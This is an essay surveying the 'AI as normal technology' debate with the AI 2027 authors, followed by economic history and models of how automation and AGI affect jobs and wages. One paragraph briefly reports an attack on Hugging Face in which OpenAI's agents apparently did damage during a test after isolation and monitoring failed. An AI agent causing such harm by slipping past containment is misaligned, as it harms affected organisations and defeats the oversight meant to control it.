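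Safety didn't come automatically either. American steamboat operators, meatpackers, mine owners and early aviation companies all cut corners to compete, and they stopped only when regulation made them bear the cost of accidents. Society didn't hold car manufacturers responsible for safety in the industry's early decades, though Andreessen uses cars as an example of a technology that people needlessly feared.

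Self-driving cars are an encouraging case. Waymo was cautious and became the leader, while its more aggressive rival Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. Social media went worse because it is hard to prove that a feed caused a particular harm and because regulators were slow. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to go the way of self-driving cars and others the way of social media. A review in Jotwell, a journal about legal scholarship, adds that their case against drastic intervention does not rule out laws on present harms such as deepfakes.

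### Superintelligence as a political story

Some critics think talk of superintelligence is part of the problem. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025), an essay in the magazine Noema, calls it an "apparatus of power". O'Sullivan notes that Altman and Elon Musk have warned of disaster while racing to build the technology. In his view, the warnings make them look like humanity's indispensable guardians, who need enormous investment, little regulation and the authority to decide for everyone else. Meanwhile, the public hears less about Amazon warehouse workers whose movements are already dictated by an algorithm.

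His evidence comes mainly from policy. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned labour and discrimination, but it imposed its strictest requirements on developers of very large models. Britain set up a taskforce, now the AI Security Institute, to focus on extreme risks.

O'Sullivan gives good reasons not to let AI executives write the rules, but a warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. His account also doesn't fit everyone who gives the warning, since Yudkowsky and Soares want the companies to stop altogether. O'Sullivan's evidence doesn't show whether concern about extinction displaced protection for workers, or whether governments would have neglected workers anyway.

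### The reply from the authors of AI 2027

*AI 2027* is a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a research group, in which AI companies automate their own research and soon reach superintelligence. It appeared two weeks before Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, and the two became competing accounts of AI's future. In mid-2025 the group responded to the essay with *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*.

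They argue that how fast AI spreads depends on the boldest users, who don't wait for their institutions to reorganise. Hospitals may take years to approve a sepsis tool, but one study found that 76% of doctors were already using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. Another found that the share of legal professionals using AI had risen from 19% to 79% in a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that such figures show how many people have tried AI, not how much they rely on it. An American Medical Association survey also found that most doctors used AI, but the uses included transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. Almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used them on any given day. The gap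 between 76% and 12% shows how much the results depend on the question asked. All these figures date from 2025 or earlier, so they can't show how fast AI is spreading now.

The AI Futures Project argues more convincingly that its scenario depends mostly on adoption by AI companies, the government and the military. The companies are skilled, lightly regulated and eager to use their own models, so national averages are a poor guide to what happens inside OpenAI or Anthropic. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that a better-designed AI would still have to wait for experiments, customers and laws. Their essay omits military AI, which is a significant gap.

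The two groups also disagree about how fast machines can learn. Self-driving cars took two decades, while some teenagers can drive passably after ten or twenty hours of practice. The AI Futures Project infers that the delay came from inefficient learning, which better AI could overcome. That may be true of driving, but even a more efficient learner would have to wait five years to see whether a drug was safe over that period.

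Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that researchers could find out whether it is. The AI Futures Project compares this to early 2020, when some people thought a pandemic too speculative to prepare for. The comparison is a fair warning against treating uncertainty as safety, but Narayanan doesn't do that. In *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), he told the magazine Persuasion that threats to humanity's existence are a valid worry and that he is glad people study them.

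In November 2025 the two sides published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that nobody has solved alignment and that current AI should not control critical systems. They also agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best humans. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would have failed if developers built and deployed strong AGI within a decade. People had to work out how to redesign factories around the dynamo, but strong AGI could help with its own redesign of work and then learn whatever new jobs resulted.

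### How the view has fared since

Narayanan and Kapoor expected benchmark scores to improve, so better scores don't refute their view. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but they thought this was weak evidence of its ability to practise law. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they have since co-written a paper that proposes measuring an agent's reliability separately from its accuracy, because reliability lags behind accuracy.

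Progress in AI research is more relevant. METR found that progress at Anthropic has sped up, with people still in control. This fits the gradual automation that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted, but it also fits the early part of an intelligence explosion. An August 2026 essay in their list, *At a glance*, concludes from two case studies that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. Two cases are very few, and the conclusion leaves open whether later agents could do it.

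The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with Narayanan and Kapoor's view. They had argued that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, and that a system must prove itself on minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones. OpenAI's agents did the damage during a test, when no customer had adopted them. But this happened partly because isolation and monitoring failed, and those are ordinary precautions that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

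They have also become more cautious about recursive self-improvement, which got little space in the original essay. In a footnote to the 2025 guide, they admitted that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved it. By July 2026, Narayanan was saying in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework was correct "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement caused a sudden break, although he denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. This makes the view easier to defend but less informative, since its main opponents also think AI will be normal until such a break.

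In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation that will study self-improvement and the obstacles to AI's spread. They wrote that adapting to advanced AI will require "dramatic institutional change". This is compatible with opposing a halt to AI development, but it is more urgent than the first essay's claim that drastic policies were unnecessary.

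Several observations would count against the normal-technology view:

- Developers build and deploy strong AGI by about 2035.
- AI takes over AI research, and the resulting gains spread through the economy in months instead of decades.
- Hospitals, courts and similar institutions quickly hand consequential decisions to AI, without the long testing that has slowed them so far.
- AI clearly beats well-equipped human teams at political forecasting, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.
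- A general-purpose personal assistant works reliably without special preparation. A comment in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?* reports that Narayanan said he would significantly change his view if this happened in 2025 or 2026.

In their joint statement, both sides expected the world of early 2029 to look much as it did in 2025, with people still doing most jobs. If little changes by then, that would be weak evidence for either view.

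## What happened to workers in past technological transitions

Altman predicts that people will find new things to do as AI takes over old jobs, and he uses the Industrial Revolution as his example. The historical evidence supports him over the long run. About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900 and fewer than 2% are today, yet most people who want a job have one, and it pays several times what their great-grandparents earned.

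But, as with the closure of the car-parts plant, an economy can recover from job losses even if some of the workers never do. This section therefore looks separately at the economy as a whole, the next generation of workers, and the people whose jobs disappeared.

### Jobs that did not exist in 1940

*New Frontiers* (David Autor, Caroline Chin and colleagues, 2024) compares editions of the US Census Bureau's index of job titles, which the Bureau adds to as new titles appear. It estimates that about 60% of American workers in 2018 were in kinds of work that did not exist in 1940, such as wind turbine technician. This is probably the best evidence for reinstatement, the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage.

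A new job title isn't always a new job. The index gained "sommelier" in 2010, but waiters had been recommending wine long before that. Before 1980, much of the new work was in offices and factories at middling pay, but since then more of it has been in well-paid professions or badly paid services. We also can't tell from an estimate that spans 78 years how long anyone waited for the new jobs, or whether the people who lost the old ones got them.

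### Sixty years of slow wages

British workers waited decades for industrialization to raise their wages much. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, found that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the real wage (wages adjusted for prices) rose by only 12%, or about 0.2% a year. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and the real wage by 123%. Allen named the period of slow wage growth after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845, just as that period was ending.

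Most of the gains went to the owners of capital. Allen estimates that the labour share fell from about 60% of national income in the late eighteenth century to about 50% by the middle of the nineteenth, while the share going to profits rose from 20% to over 40%.

He thinks this happened because the new technology required mills, machines and cities faster than savers could pay for them. Capital was scarce, and machines and workers were poor substitutes for each other, so owners could earn a higher return and take a larger share of income. They saved and invested part of their profits, and by about 1850 the capital stock had caught up with the technology. From then on, wages rose with productivity.

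If Allen is right, the pause in wage growth was a transition cost on the way to general gain, because the profits paid for the investment that later raised wages. But the recovery depended on machines still requiring workers, and AI might not. Both technology and population growth contributed to the pause. When Allen ran his model without the population growth, wages kept up with output fairly well.

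Other economic historians dispute the figures. Allen relies on a wage series by Charles Feinstein, and his main critic, Gregory Clark, uses a different index of the cost of living. Acemoglu and Johnson (2024), in *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson*, report that real wages rose by 21% between 1770 and 1833 on Feinstein's wage series and by 40% on Clark's. A third measure, based on farm wages, gives 8% or 13%, depending on the price index. Even Clark's figure is only about half a percent a year, and Allen points out that Clark's series also has a pause, though a milder one.

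Crafts (2022), in *Slow real wage growth during the Industrial Revolution*, accepts that workers' purchasing power grew more slowly than output but finds that workers' share of income hardly changed. This is possible because workers don't buy the same things they make. Suppose a mill hand's wage and the price of bread stay the same while the price of cloth halves. Her wage is now worth twice as much cloth, so her employer hasn't gained at her expense, but she can't buy any more bread.

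So the dispute is partly about whether capitalists took the gains or the gains were small and mostly made cloth cheaper. Either way, workers' living standards rose very slowly for decades. Someone who started work at fifteen in 1780 would have been 75 by 1840, so the pause was temporary for the British economy but lasted longer than a working life.

### Spinners, weavers and Luddites

National averages hide enormous differences between trades. The cotton industry shows this best because it mechanised twice, with very different results.

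Spinning was mechanised first. According to Acemoglu and Johnson, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours of work in the early 1700s and only 300 hours by about 1795. Workers rioted against the spinning machines in 1779 but then mostly gave up, because cheap yarn had created a boom in weaving. Many former spinners became weavers, working on handlooms at home. This seemed to show that machines always create as much work as they destroy, and in 1819 the economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour.

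Handloom weavers' average weekly wage fell from 240 old pence, or one pound, in 1806 to 99 pence in 1820. A weaver's weekly income bought an average of 281 pounds of basic food around 1800 and 103 pounds by the early 1820s. But the number of handloom weavers kept rising, from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, and there were still more than 200,000 in the early 1830s.

Handloom weavers stayed in the trade partly because they valued their independence and hated factory discipline. They also had few other choices. Cotton factories employed only 11,000 weavers in 1820, and many of those were women and children, whom owners could pay less and control more easily. Spinning had already mechanised, and no other industry nearby was growing fast enough to employ them.

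The power loom can't explain the whole collapse, though. Britain had 2,400 power looms in 1813 and 14,150 in 1820, only about one for every seventeen handloom weavers. Much of the fall in wages therefore came before machines did much of the weaving. Weaving was easy to learn, and the number of weavers had more than doubled since 1788, so overcrowding probably contributed. If so, the boom that had helped the spinners later hurt the weavers. Power looms spread quickly in the 1820s, and wages fell further.

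Between 1811 and 1816, some textile workers, known as the Luddites, broke machines in Nottinghamshire, Yorkshire and Lancashire. Many did not object to machinery itself. The Nottinghamshire stocking makers had used knitting frames for generations, and often attacked only the frames of employers who cut pay or made shoddy goods. Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death in 1812, and the authorities hanged seventeen men at York the following January. The Luddites were largely right about what would happen to their own trades, although people now use "Luddite" to mean someone with a foolish fear of technology.

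Legal protest was hardly more successful. Fewer than one man in ten could vote, and the law prevented workers from bargaining together. In August 1819 perhaps 60,000 people, many of them angry about weavers' wages, gathered in Manchester to demand political reform. Troops broke up the meeting by force in what became known as the Peterloo Massacre.

Two years later, Ricardo announced that he had changed his mind. He added a chapter on machinery to his main book, and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work people did, nobody would need labour. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably influenced him, though historians have found no particular moment when he changed his view. Ricardo may also still have believed that higher productivity would raise the demand for labour in the long run.

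### The telephone operators and their successors

The record for telephone operators is much better. In the early twentieth century, an operator, usually a young woman, connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. The telephone company AT&T was the largest employer in the United States. Between 1920 and 1940, exchanges serving over half of the American network changed to dial equipment, which let callers connect their own calls.

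The switch from telephone operators to dial service makes a good natural experiment because it usually reached a whole town at once, and similar towns switched at different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, while Lowell, a similar mill town ten miles away, switched in 1939. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) compares 261 small and medium-sized cities that switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not. Wherever dial service arrived, the number of young women working as operators immediately fell by 50 to 80%.

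The next generation found other work. AT&T had mostly hired young, white, American-born women as telephone operators. About 2% of those with jobs were operators, and a much larger share had done the work at some point. When the operator jobs disappeared, this group's employment rate did not measurably change. More of them became typists and secretaries, at similar pay, or worked in restaurants, usually for less. The average pay of the occupations they entered fell by about 1%, and by about 2% for those aged 16 to 20.

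Feigenbaum and Gross checked whether the young women had pushed other people out of these jobs or driven wages down, and found no sign of either. Most of the growth in secretarial work was in industries that hadn't employed secretaries before, which suggests that employers had found new uses for people who were now easier to hire. The evidence is not conclusive, because the margin of error on employment only just excludes a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs, and wages could have risen or fallen by 10% without the study detecting it. The adjustment also seems to have gone less well in manufacturing cities and where the Great Depression had left demand weak.

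Women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees from a genealogy website to follow them from one census to the next, even if they changed their names when they married. They compared the operators with similar working women from the same neighbourhoods, in cities that switched and cities that did not. A decade later, the change had made operators who had been 26 or older about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at all. Operators of all ages who still had jobs were in occupations that paid about 5% less than they could otherwise have expected.

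These averages are modest partly because most young operators would have left within ten years anyway, often to get married. The loss was concentrated among women who had made a career of the job, and it was little comfort to them that teenagers in the same town could now become typists.

### What losing a job does to a person

Censuses taken ten years apart don't show what happened to the operators' pay in between. Modern payroll records do track workers' pay over such intervals, and economists have used them to study people who lost long-held jobs. They usually focus on large layoffs, such as plant closures, because these include good workers, while someone dismissed alone may have been chosen for poor performance.

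*Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) followed long-serving Pennsylvania workers who left struggling firms in the early and mid-1980s. Their long-term losses averaged 25% of their earnings per year, or $10,000 a year for someone who had earned $40,000. The losses began before the workers left and depended only slightly on their age or sex. Workers who found new jobs at similar firms also had large losses, so losing a place in a declining industry doesn't fully explain them.

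More recent evidence is similar. Lachowska, Mas and Woodbury (2018), in *Sources of Displaced Workers’ Long-Term Earnings Losses*, studied people in Washington State who lost their jobs during the Great Recession. Five years later, they still earned about 16% less than a comparison group. The main reason was lower hourly pay rather than fewer hours. Their hourly pay had dropped when they lost their jobs, and it recovered slowly.

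Job loss can also shorten lives. Sullivan and von Wachter (2009), in *Job Displacement and Mortality*, matched the records of male Pennsylvania workers to US deaths from 1980 to 2006. In the year after a long-serving worker lost his job, his risk of dying was 50 to 100% higher than expected. Most of this increase soon disappeared, but twenty years later the risk was still 10 to 15% higher. If the added risk lasted for life, a man who lost his job at forty would die a year or more earlier.

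None of these figures applies directly to everyone who might lose a job to AI. The workers had lost their jobs for many reasons, including recessions and foreign competition, and people with long service have the most to lose. Steven Davis and Till von Wachter found in 2011 that losses also depend on the national unemployment rate. A mass layoff cost the men who lost their jobs the equivalent of 1.4 years' earnings over the following decades if the rate was below 6%, but 2.8 years' if it was above 8%.

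Still, "temporary" is a much worse description of what happened to these people than of what happened to the economy around them.

### Towns after the China shock

The effects on local economies often fall between those on the nation and those on individual workers. The best-known example is the China shock, the surge of Chinese imports into the United States in the 1990s and 2000s. Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divided the country into 722 local labour markets and compared those whose factories made the same things as China, such as furniture and toys, with those whose factories didn't. In 2013 they attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition. A later study estimated that this competition led to the loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs in total between 1999 and 2011.

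Few people moved to other industries or towns, although standard economic theory predicted that they would. The growth in imports levelled off around 2010, but in 2019 the worst-hit places still had lower incomes and a smaller share of adults in work.

In *Places versus People* (2025), Autor and colleagues used records of individual workers to show that the number of jobs in the affected places had more than recovered after 2010, but that mostly different people held them. Many of the new workers had been too young to work when the shock came. They were more likely to be women, immigrants or graduates, and they worked mainly in services such as health care and retail, often for low pay. The former factory workers mostly did not share in the recovery. This is much like what happened after telephone exchanges changed to dial, except that in this case the worst-hit places also had a smaller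 share of people in work.

The China shock came from trade and may be a misleading guide to technology. Imports devastated towns that depended on one industry, whereas telephone operators were a small part of the workforce in every city. In a 2015 comparison, Autor, Dorn and Hanson found that places with a lot of routine work that computers could do had not lost jobs overall, although they had lost many of their middle-wage jobs. An AI system that replaced call-centre staff might therefore do the most lasting damage in towns with little other work.

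### How much of the gain came from technology

British wages eventually rose with output, but technology may not have been the only cause. Allen attributes the rise mostly to technology and the investment that put the new machines to use. His model reproduces the mid-nineteenth-century change without including unions or voting rights. He accepts that cheap American grain and the chance to emigrate also helped, but does not think they were fundamental.

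Acemoglu and Johnson put more emphasis on the kind of technology and on politics. Power looms had mainly replaced people, but railways and heavy industry created new tasks in engineering, maintenance and clerical work. In their view, workers also needed votes and unions to get a fair share of what they produced.

The dates count against a mainly political explanation. Wages were already rising in the 1840s, but most working men in the towns could not vote until 1867, and farm labourers could not until 1884. Parliament gave unions a secure legal status in 1871 and made schooling compulsory in England in 1880. These reforms can't have started the rise in wages, though they may have helped to sustain it. Allen's model fits less well after 1860, and its success before then doesn't prove that politics was unimportant later, when productivity, schooling and union membership were all growing at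 the same time.

Much of what made life better also didn't come from wages. In one part of Manchester, 7,095 people shared 33 toilets. No mill worker could fix that with higher pay, so towns had to build sewers and supply clean water. Machines made it possible to produce more in a shorter day, but owners often used them to employ children for very long hours until Parliament restricted child labour in textile mills in 1833. In 1847, still before most workers could vote, it limited women and teenagers to ten hours a day.

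Universal suffrage, free schools and clean water did not guarantee that workers would share fully in the gains from technology. Britain and the United States had all three by about 1970, but average real wages were flat again after that, although output per worker kept growing, according to Allen (2021), *Technical change, globalisation and the labour market*, which covers four centuries of the two countries' history. Other ways of measuring prices show some growth in real wages over that period.

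## Whether AI that can do most work breaks the historical pattern

Employment recovered from past technological transitions because there was always other work for people to do. Spinners became weavers, and young women who would once have become telephone operators became typists. Machines took over one kind of work at a time, and a person could usually learn a new job faster than an engineer could build a machine to do it. AGI might be able to do new jobs before people can learn them.

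### There is no fixed amount of work

Economists usually answer the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do by pointing to the lump of labour fallacy. This is the mistaken belief that an economy contains a fixed amount of work, so that every job a machine takes is lost for good. Suppose a new loom halves the price of shirts. A family that used to spend $400 a year on shirts now spends $200 on them and the other $200 in restaurants, which hire more cooks. Some weavers may suffer, but the total number of jobs need not fall.

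This is a good answer to anyone who counts the jobs AI could do and subtracts them from the total, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks AI will do the cooking too. If a kitchen robot costs less than a cook, the family's extra $200 pays for robots. Endless wants would guarantee endless demand for work, but not for human workers. The reply also covers only the number of jobs, not their pay. Britain had more handloom weavers in 1820 than in 1806, but they earned less than half as much.

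### What automation does to the demand for workers

A model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo makes the dispute more precise. It treats production as many tasks, each done by people or machines, whichever can do it more cheaply. In this model, a new technology can change the demand for workers in three ways.

An imaginary insurer employs 60 clerks who process claims and 40 agents who visit customers. Software takes over the claims, and the 60 clerks lose their tasks (the displacement effect). Insurance becomes cheaper, so the firm sells 50% more policies and needs 60 agents instead of 40 (the productivity effect). It also needs 25 people for new tasks, auditing the software and hearing appeals (the reinstatement effect). The firm now employs 85 people instead of 100. Whether the other 15 find work depends on what customers do with the money they save.

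If the software were only slightly cheaper than the clerks, the clerks would still lose their jobs, but the price of insurance would barely fall and the firm would need few extra agents. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation. Mediocre AI could therefore be worse for workers than excellent AI, as long as people still have other tasks to move to.

New tasks have not always offset the displacement of labour by automation. In 2019, Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated that from 1947 to 1987, displacement reduced American demand for labour by about 0.5% a year and new tasks raised it by about the same amount. Over the next thirty years, displacement reduced demand by about 0.7% a year, while new tasks raised it by about 0.35%.

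If AI could do nearly everything, both forces that help workers would weaken. The productivity effect raises demand for people only in tasks that machines have not taken over, and new tasks help workers only if people have the advantage in them.

### Keeping a job when AI is better at everything

Andreessen argues that comparative advantage would keep people employed even if AI could do most work. A numerical example shows that he is right about employment, but also why employment alone may not be enough.

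Suppose an AI can check 100 engineering designs or answer 20 customer letters in one hour of computing (a machine-hour). A person can check one design or answer 10 letters in an hour. The AI is therefore 100 times as fast as the person at checking designs, but only twice as fast at answering letters.

Computing is scarce, and the firm can use a machine-hour either to make 100 design checks, worth $10 each, or to answer 20 letters. A person who answers 10 letters in an hour frees half a machine-hour, enough for 50 design checks worth $500. The firm would therefore gain by paying her less than $500 an hour, even though the AI could do her job twice as fast.

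If companies build so many data centres that anyone can rent more computing cheaply, the firm no longer has to take the AI off design work to answer letters. The person still saves the firm half a machine-hour, but that time is worth much less.

| Price of a machine-hour | Most the firm would pay a person per hour |
|---|---|
| $1,000 | $500 |
| $100 | $50 |
| $20 | $10 |
| $2 | $1 |

She has a comparative advantage in letters in every row, so there is always some wage at which a firm would gain by hiring her, but that wage may be too low to live on.

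A lower wage in dollars would not necessarily make her poorer, because AI would also make many of the things she buys cheaper. If all prices fell as fast as the price of computing, she could buy as much as before. But food and housing require land and energy, which data centres also need, so her standard of living would depend on which things stayed scarce.

The economist Wassily Leontief compared workers to horses in 1983. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules during the First World War and about 3 million by 1960. Horses kept their comparative advantage, since there was always some job at which a tractor's lead over them was smallest. But once tractors were cheap enough, most horses' work was worth less than the cost of their hay and stabling.

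Unlike horses, which could sell little except their strength, people have moved from farms to factories to offices. People can also own shares in the companies whose machines replace them, and vote for pensions. The ability to change occupations would matter less if AI could learn new ones as quickly as people do. Shares and votes could still give people an income without well-paid work, but they are no reason to expect work to keep paying well.

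### Restrepo's long-run economy

A related comparison is that people would be to AGI what ants are to people. Benzell and Fradkin, in *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, point out that an AGI might still find it useful to trade with us, because it would have other uses for its time. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out mathematically how much that trade would be worth to us. He joined an economic advisory council at Anthropic in May 2025.

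He assumes that developers eventually learn how to do every kind of valuable work, including physical work done through machines, with some finite amount of computing. He also assumes that the total amount of computing keeps growing without limit.

Restrepo then distinguishes bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work includes producing energy, growing food and doing science, while supplementary work might include live performance, hospitality and academic economists' research.

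He concludes that AI will eventually take part in all bottleneck work, even where people have a comparative advantage. If AI produced only energy, for example, and left farming to people, energy would grow a thousandfold while the food supply stayed the same, so it would be worth moving some computing into farming. People might keep some supplementary work, but only because it paid too little to be worth automating.

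In the long run, the most a worker can earn is W = A × C, where C is the computing needed to replace her at the task hardest to automate and A is the output that one more unit of computing would produce. In the letters example, C was half a machine-hour and A was the machine-hour's price. But Restrepo measures A in real goods, and A settles at a constant level instead of falling towards zero, so wages stop growing but do not disappear.

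Labour's share of income falls toward zero as computing grows. Suppose that replacing all human workers would take 100 units of computing. If the economy has another 100 units, workers can receive at most half of its income. With 900 units their share is at most 10%, and with 9,900 it is at most 1%. Their wages need not fall, because their share also shrinks when wages stay the same and total income grows.

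The world is nowhere near that point. Restrepo cites estimates that a brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second, and a 2023 estimate that all the world's computers could together perform about 10²¹, which would equal only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. But he also cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second, which would be far more than all human brains combined.

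He also argues that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could move to a zone without AGI, produce what they used to produce, and be better off. This argument assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. He acknowledges that it fails if the zone has to compete with the AI economy for something else, such as land. Horses were in roughly that position when tractors replaced them, because they had no pasture of their own. The result also applies only to total wages, so a surgeon could lose most of her income even if workers as a whole gained.

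Restrepo's second model lets AI do scientific research as well. His equations imply that wages then keep rising with technology, though more slowly than output. If computing grew by 10% a year, for instance, and ideas became harder to find at a moderate rate, output might grow by 20% a year and wages by 10%. Workers would become much richer, but their share of income would dwindle.

People who doubt these conclusions mostly dispute the first assumption. Physical skills are often harder to automate than abstract reasoning, an observation known as Moravec's paradox. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that if even one essential physical task could never be automated, labour could keep a constant share of income. If that task accounted for 30% of the value of output, workers would receive 30%, however much computing there was. The result is correct, but it assumes that such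 a task exists and doesn't show that one does.

Some customers may also insist on a person. Restrepo answers that an AI therapist that was always available and knew you perfectly might make up for the missing human touch. This seems plausible for medicine, where patients mainly want to get well, but less so for a wedding or a football match, where people pay partly for the company of others.

### Wages that rise, collapse or both

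Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, arrange all human tasks by complexity and let machines take over the simplest first. Wages then depend on a race between automation and investment. Automation pushes people into the remaining tasks, while investment gives them more machines to work with and raises the value of what they do.

If there are always enough tasks too complex for machines, wages can rise forever. If human abilities have a limit and machines reach it, wages collapse to what a machine would earn for the same work. Wages can also fall earlier if automation advances faster than investment. That earlier fall resembles Allen's explanation of Engels' pause, except that British wages recovered because the new machines still needed workers.

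Korinek and Suh consider full automation within 20 years and within 5. Wages collapse in both scenarios, but sooner in the second. In another scenario, AI also automates research, and technology improves so quickly that wages recover and grow at an accelerating rate, even as labour's share of income keeps falling. But they also expect scarce resources such as land to limit growth eventually, and none of their models includes both this limit and automated research.

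Korinek and Suh disagree with Restrepo about whether total wages can fall, apparently because their models start from different economies. Restrepo's economy has no computers before AGI, so workers lose nothing by going back to it. In Korinek and Suh's, people already depend on machines for much of what they produce, and the owners may find better uses for those machines. This is closer to a modern economy, where a group of workers who wanted to do without AI would still need factories, roads and farmland.

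Korinek (2024) writes in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that before the Industrial Revolution, land was the scarce resource and most people lived near subsistence. Then labour became scarce, and average pay rose to about 20 times subsistence. He sees no reason why labour should keep that special position once machines can replace it.

### Young workers and the payroll data

AI has not broken the historical pattern yet. American employers added 165,000 jobs in October 2026 and unemployment fell to 4.1%, according to PJ Media's *AI Spending and Hiring Are Driving the Economy* (2026). Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports the results of a survey of more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries, published in December by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. In the past year, 11% of firms using AI had cut staff, compared with 12% of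 other firms, while 39% of those using AI had grown. Only 9% of the firms that had cut staff said AI was a major reason.

American companies have blamed AI for about 208,000 job cuts since May 2023, according to Goldman Sachs. This count is a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs, because a company may blame AI rather than admit to weak sales, and because the count leaves out people whom companies never hired.

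There is more evidence of an effect on people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used payroll records from ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month. They divided occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other jobs. The gap was 15% a year earlier.

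Older workers in the same occupations had no comparable gap, and employment in the most exposed group as a whole still grew by 4%. The gap among the young came from less hiring, not more departures. It was concentrated in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where people mostly use it to help them do the work themselves. Higher interest rates, for example, would not obviously produce that pattern.

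But Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown that AI caused the gap. In their regressions, the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 18 percentage points behind the least exposed fifth. The difference shrinks to 9 points after adjusting for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees. That may mean something other than AI hurt educated workers, or that AI is best at the kind of knowledge colleges teach. In a national survey, the gap from 2022 to 2024 was only about 2 points, with a margin of error that includes zero, compared with 13 points in the payroll data over a comparable period.

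### Is it remote work?

Lambert and Schindler (2026) offer another explanation in *The Broken Ladder*. A new graduate needs someone to answer questions and check her work, which is harder when her manager is at home. Firms that allow remote work may therefore prefer experienced staff. The jobs people can do from home are also largely the ones AI can help with, so the effects of remote work and AI are easy to confuse.

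Researchers studied 243 million hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, AI exposure and remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in junior workers' share of hires by 2025 in highly exposed occupations, relative to much less exposed ones. When the researchers included both in the same analysis, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI mostly disappeared.

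The timing also counts against AI as the cause of the fall in junior hiring. The Harvard economist David Deming notes in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT appeared. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports a similar pattern in more than 10 million LinkedIn profiles of graduates. Federal Reserve researchers estimated that remote work could explain as much as 64% of the rise in youth unemployment since the pandemic, according to Fortune (2026).

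Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that jobs exposed to AI had boomed during the pandemic and were back to their earlier relative position by November 2022. If the decline were only a return to normal, it should have ended then, but it continued for more than three years. Among jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, they also found slower growth for young workers in the more exposed ones. When they applied Lambert and Schindler's method to the payroll data as closely as they could, AI exposure still predicted less junior hiring. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from differences in the data.

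Both explanations could be partly right. Deming argues in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that the pandemic broke junior jobs into separate digital tasks, which made the work easier to automate.

### Denmark, graduates and the latest evidence

Studies based on exposure to AI can't show whether the firms that stopped hiring were the ones using it. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could check this in Denmark because they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists and office clerks.

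In Denmark, two years after ChatGPT appeared, workers who used chatbots had the same earnings and hours as similar workers who did not, and the estimates rule out average effects larger than 2%. Early-career employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen there too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbot use than at others. This is strong evidence that chatbots had not caused the fall. But the records stop in December 2024, before firms made much use of agents that can finish a long task alone. Comparing firms would also miss any harm AI did to all of them equally.

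The survey also offers some evidence of reinstatement. About 8% of chatbot users whose employers did not promote the tools had taken on entirely new tasks because of them, such as checking the output. The share was about 17% among users whose employers did promote them.

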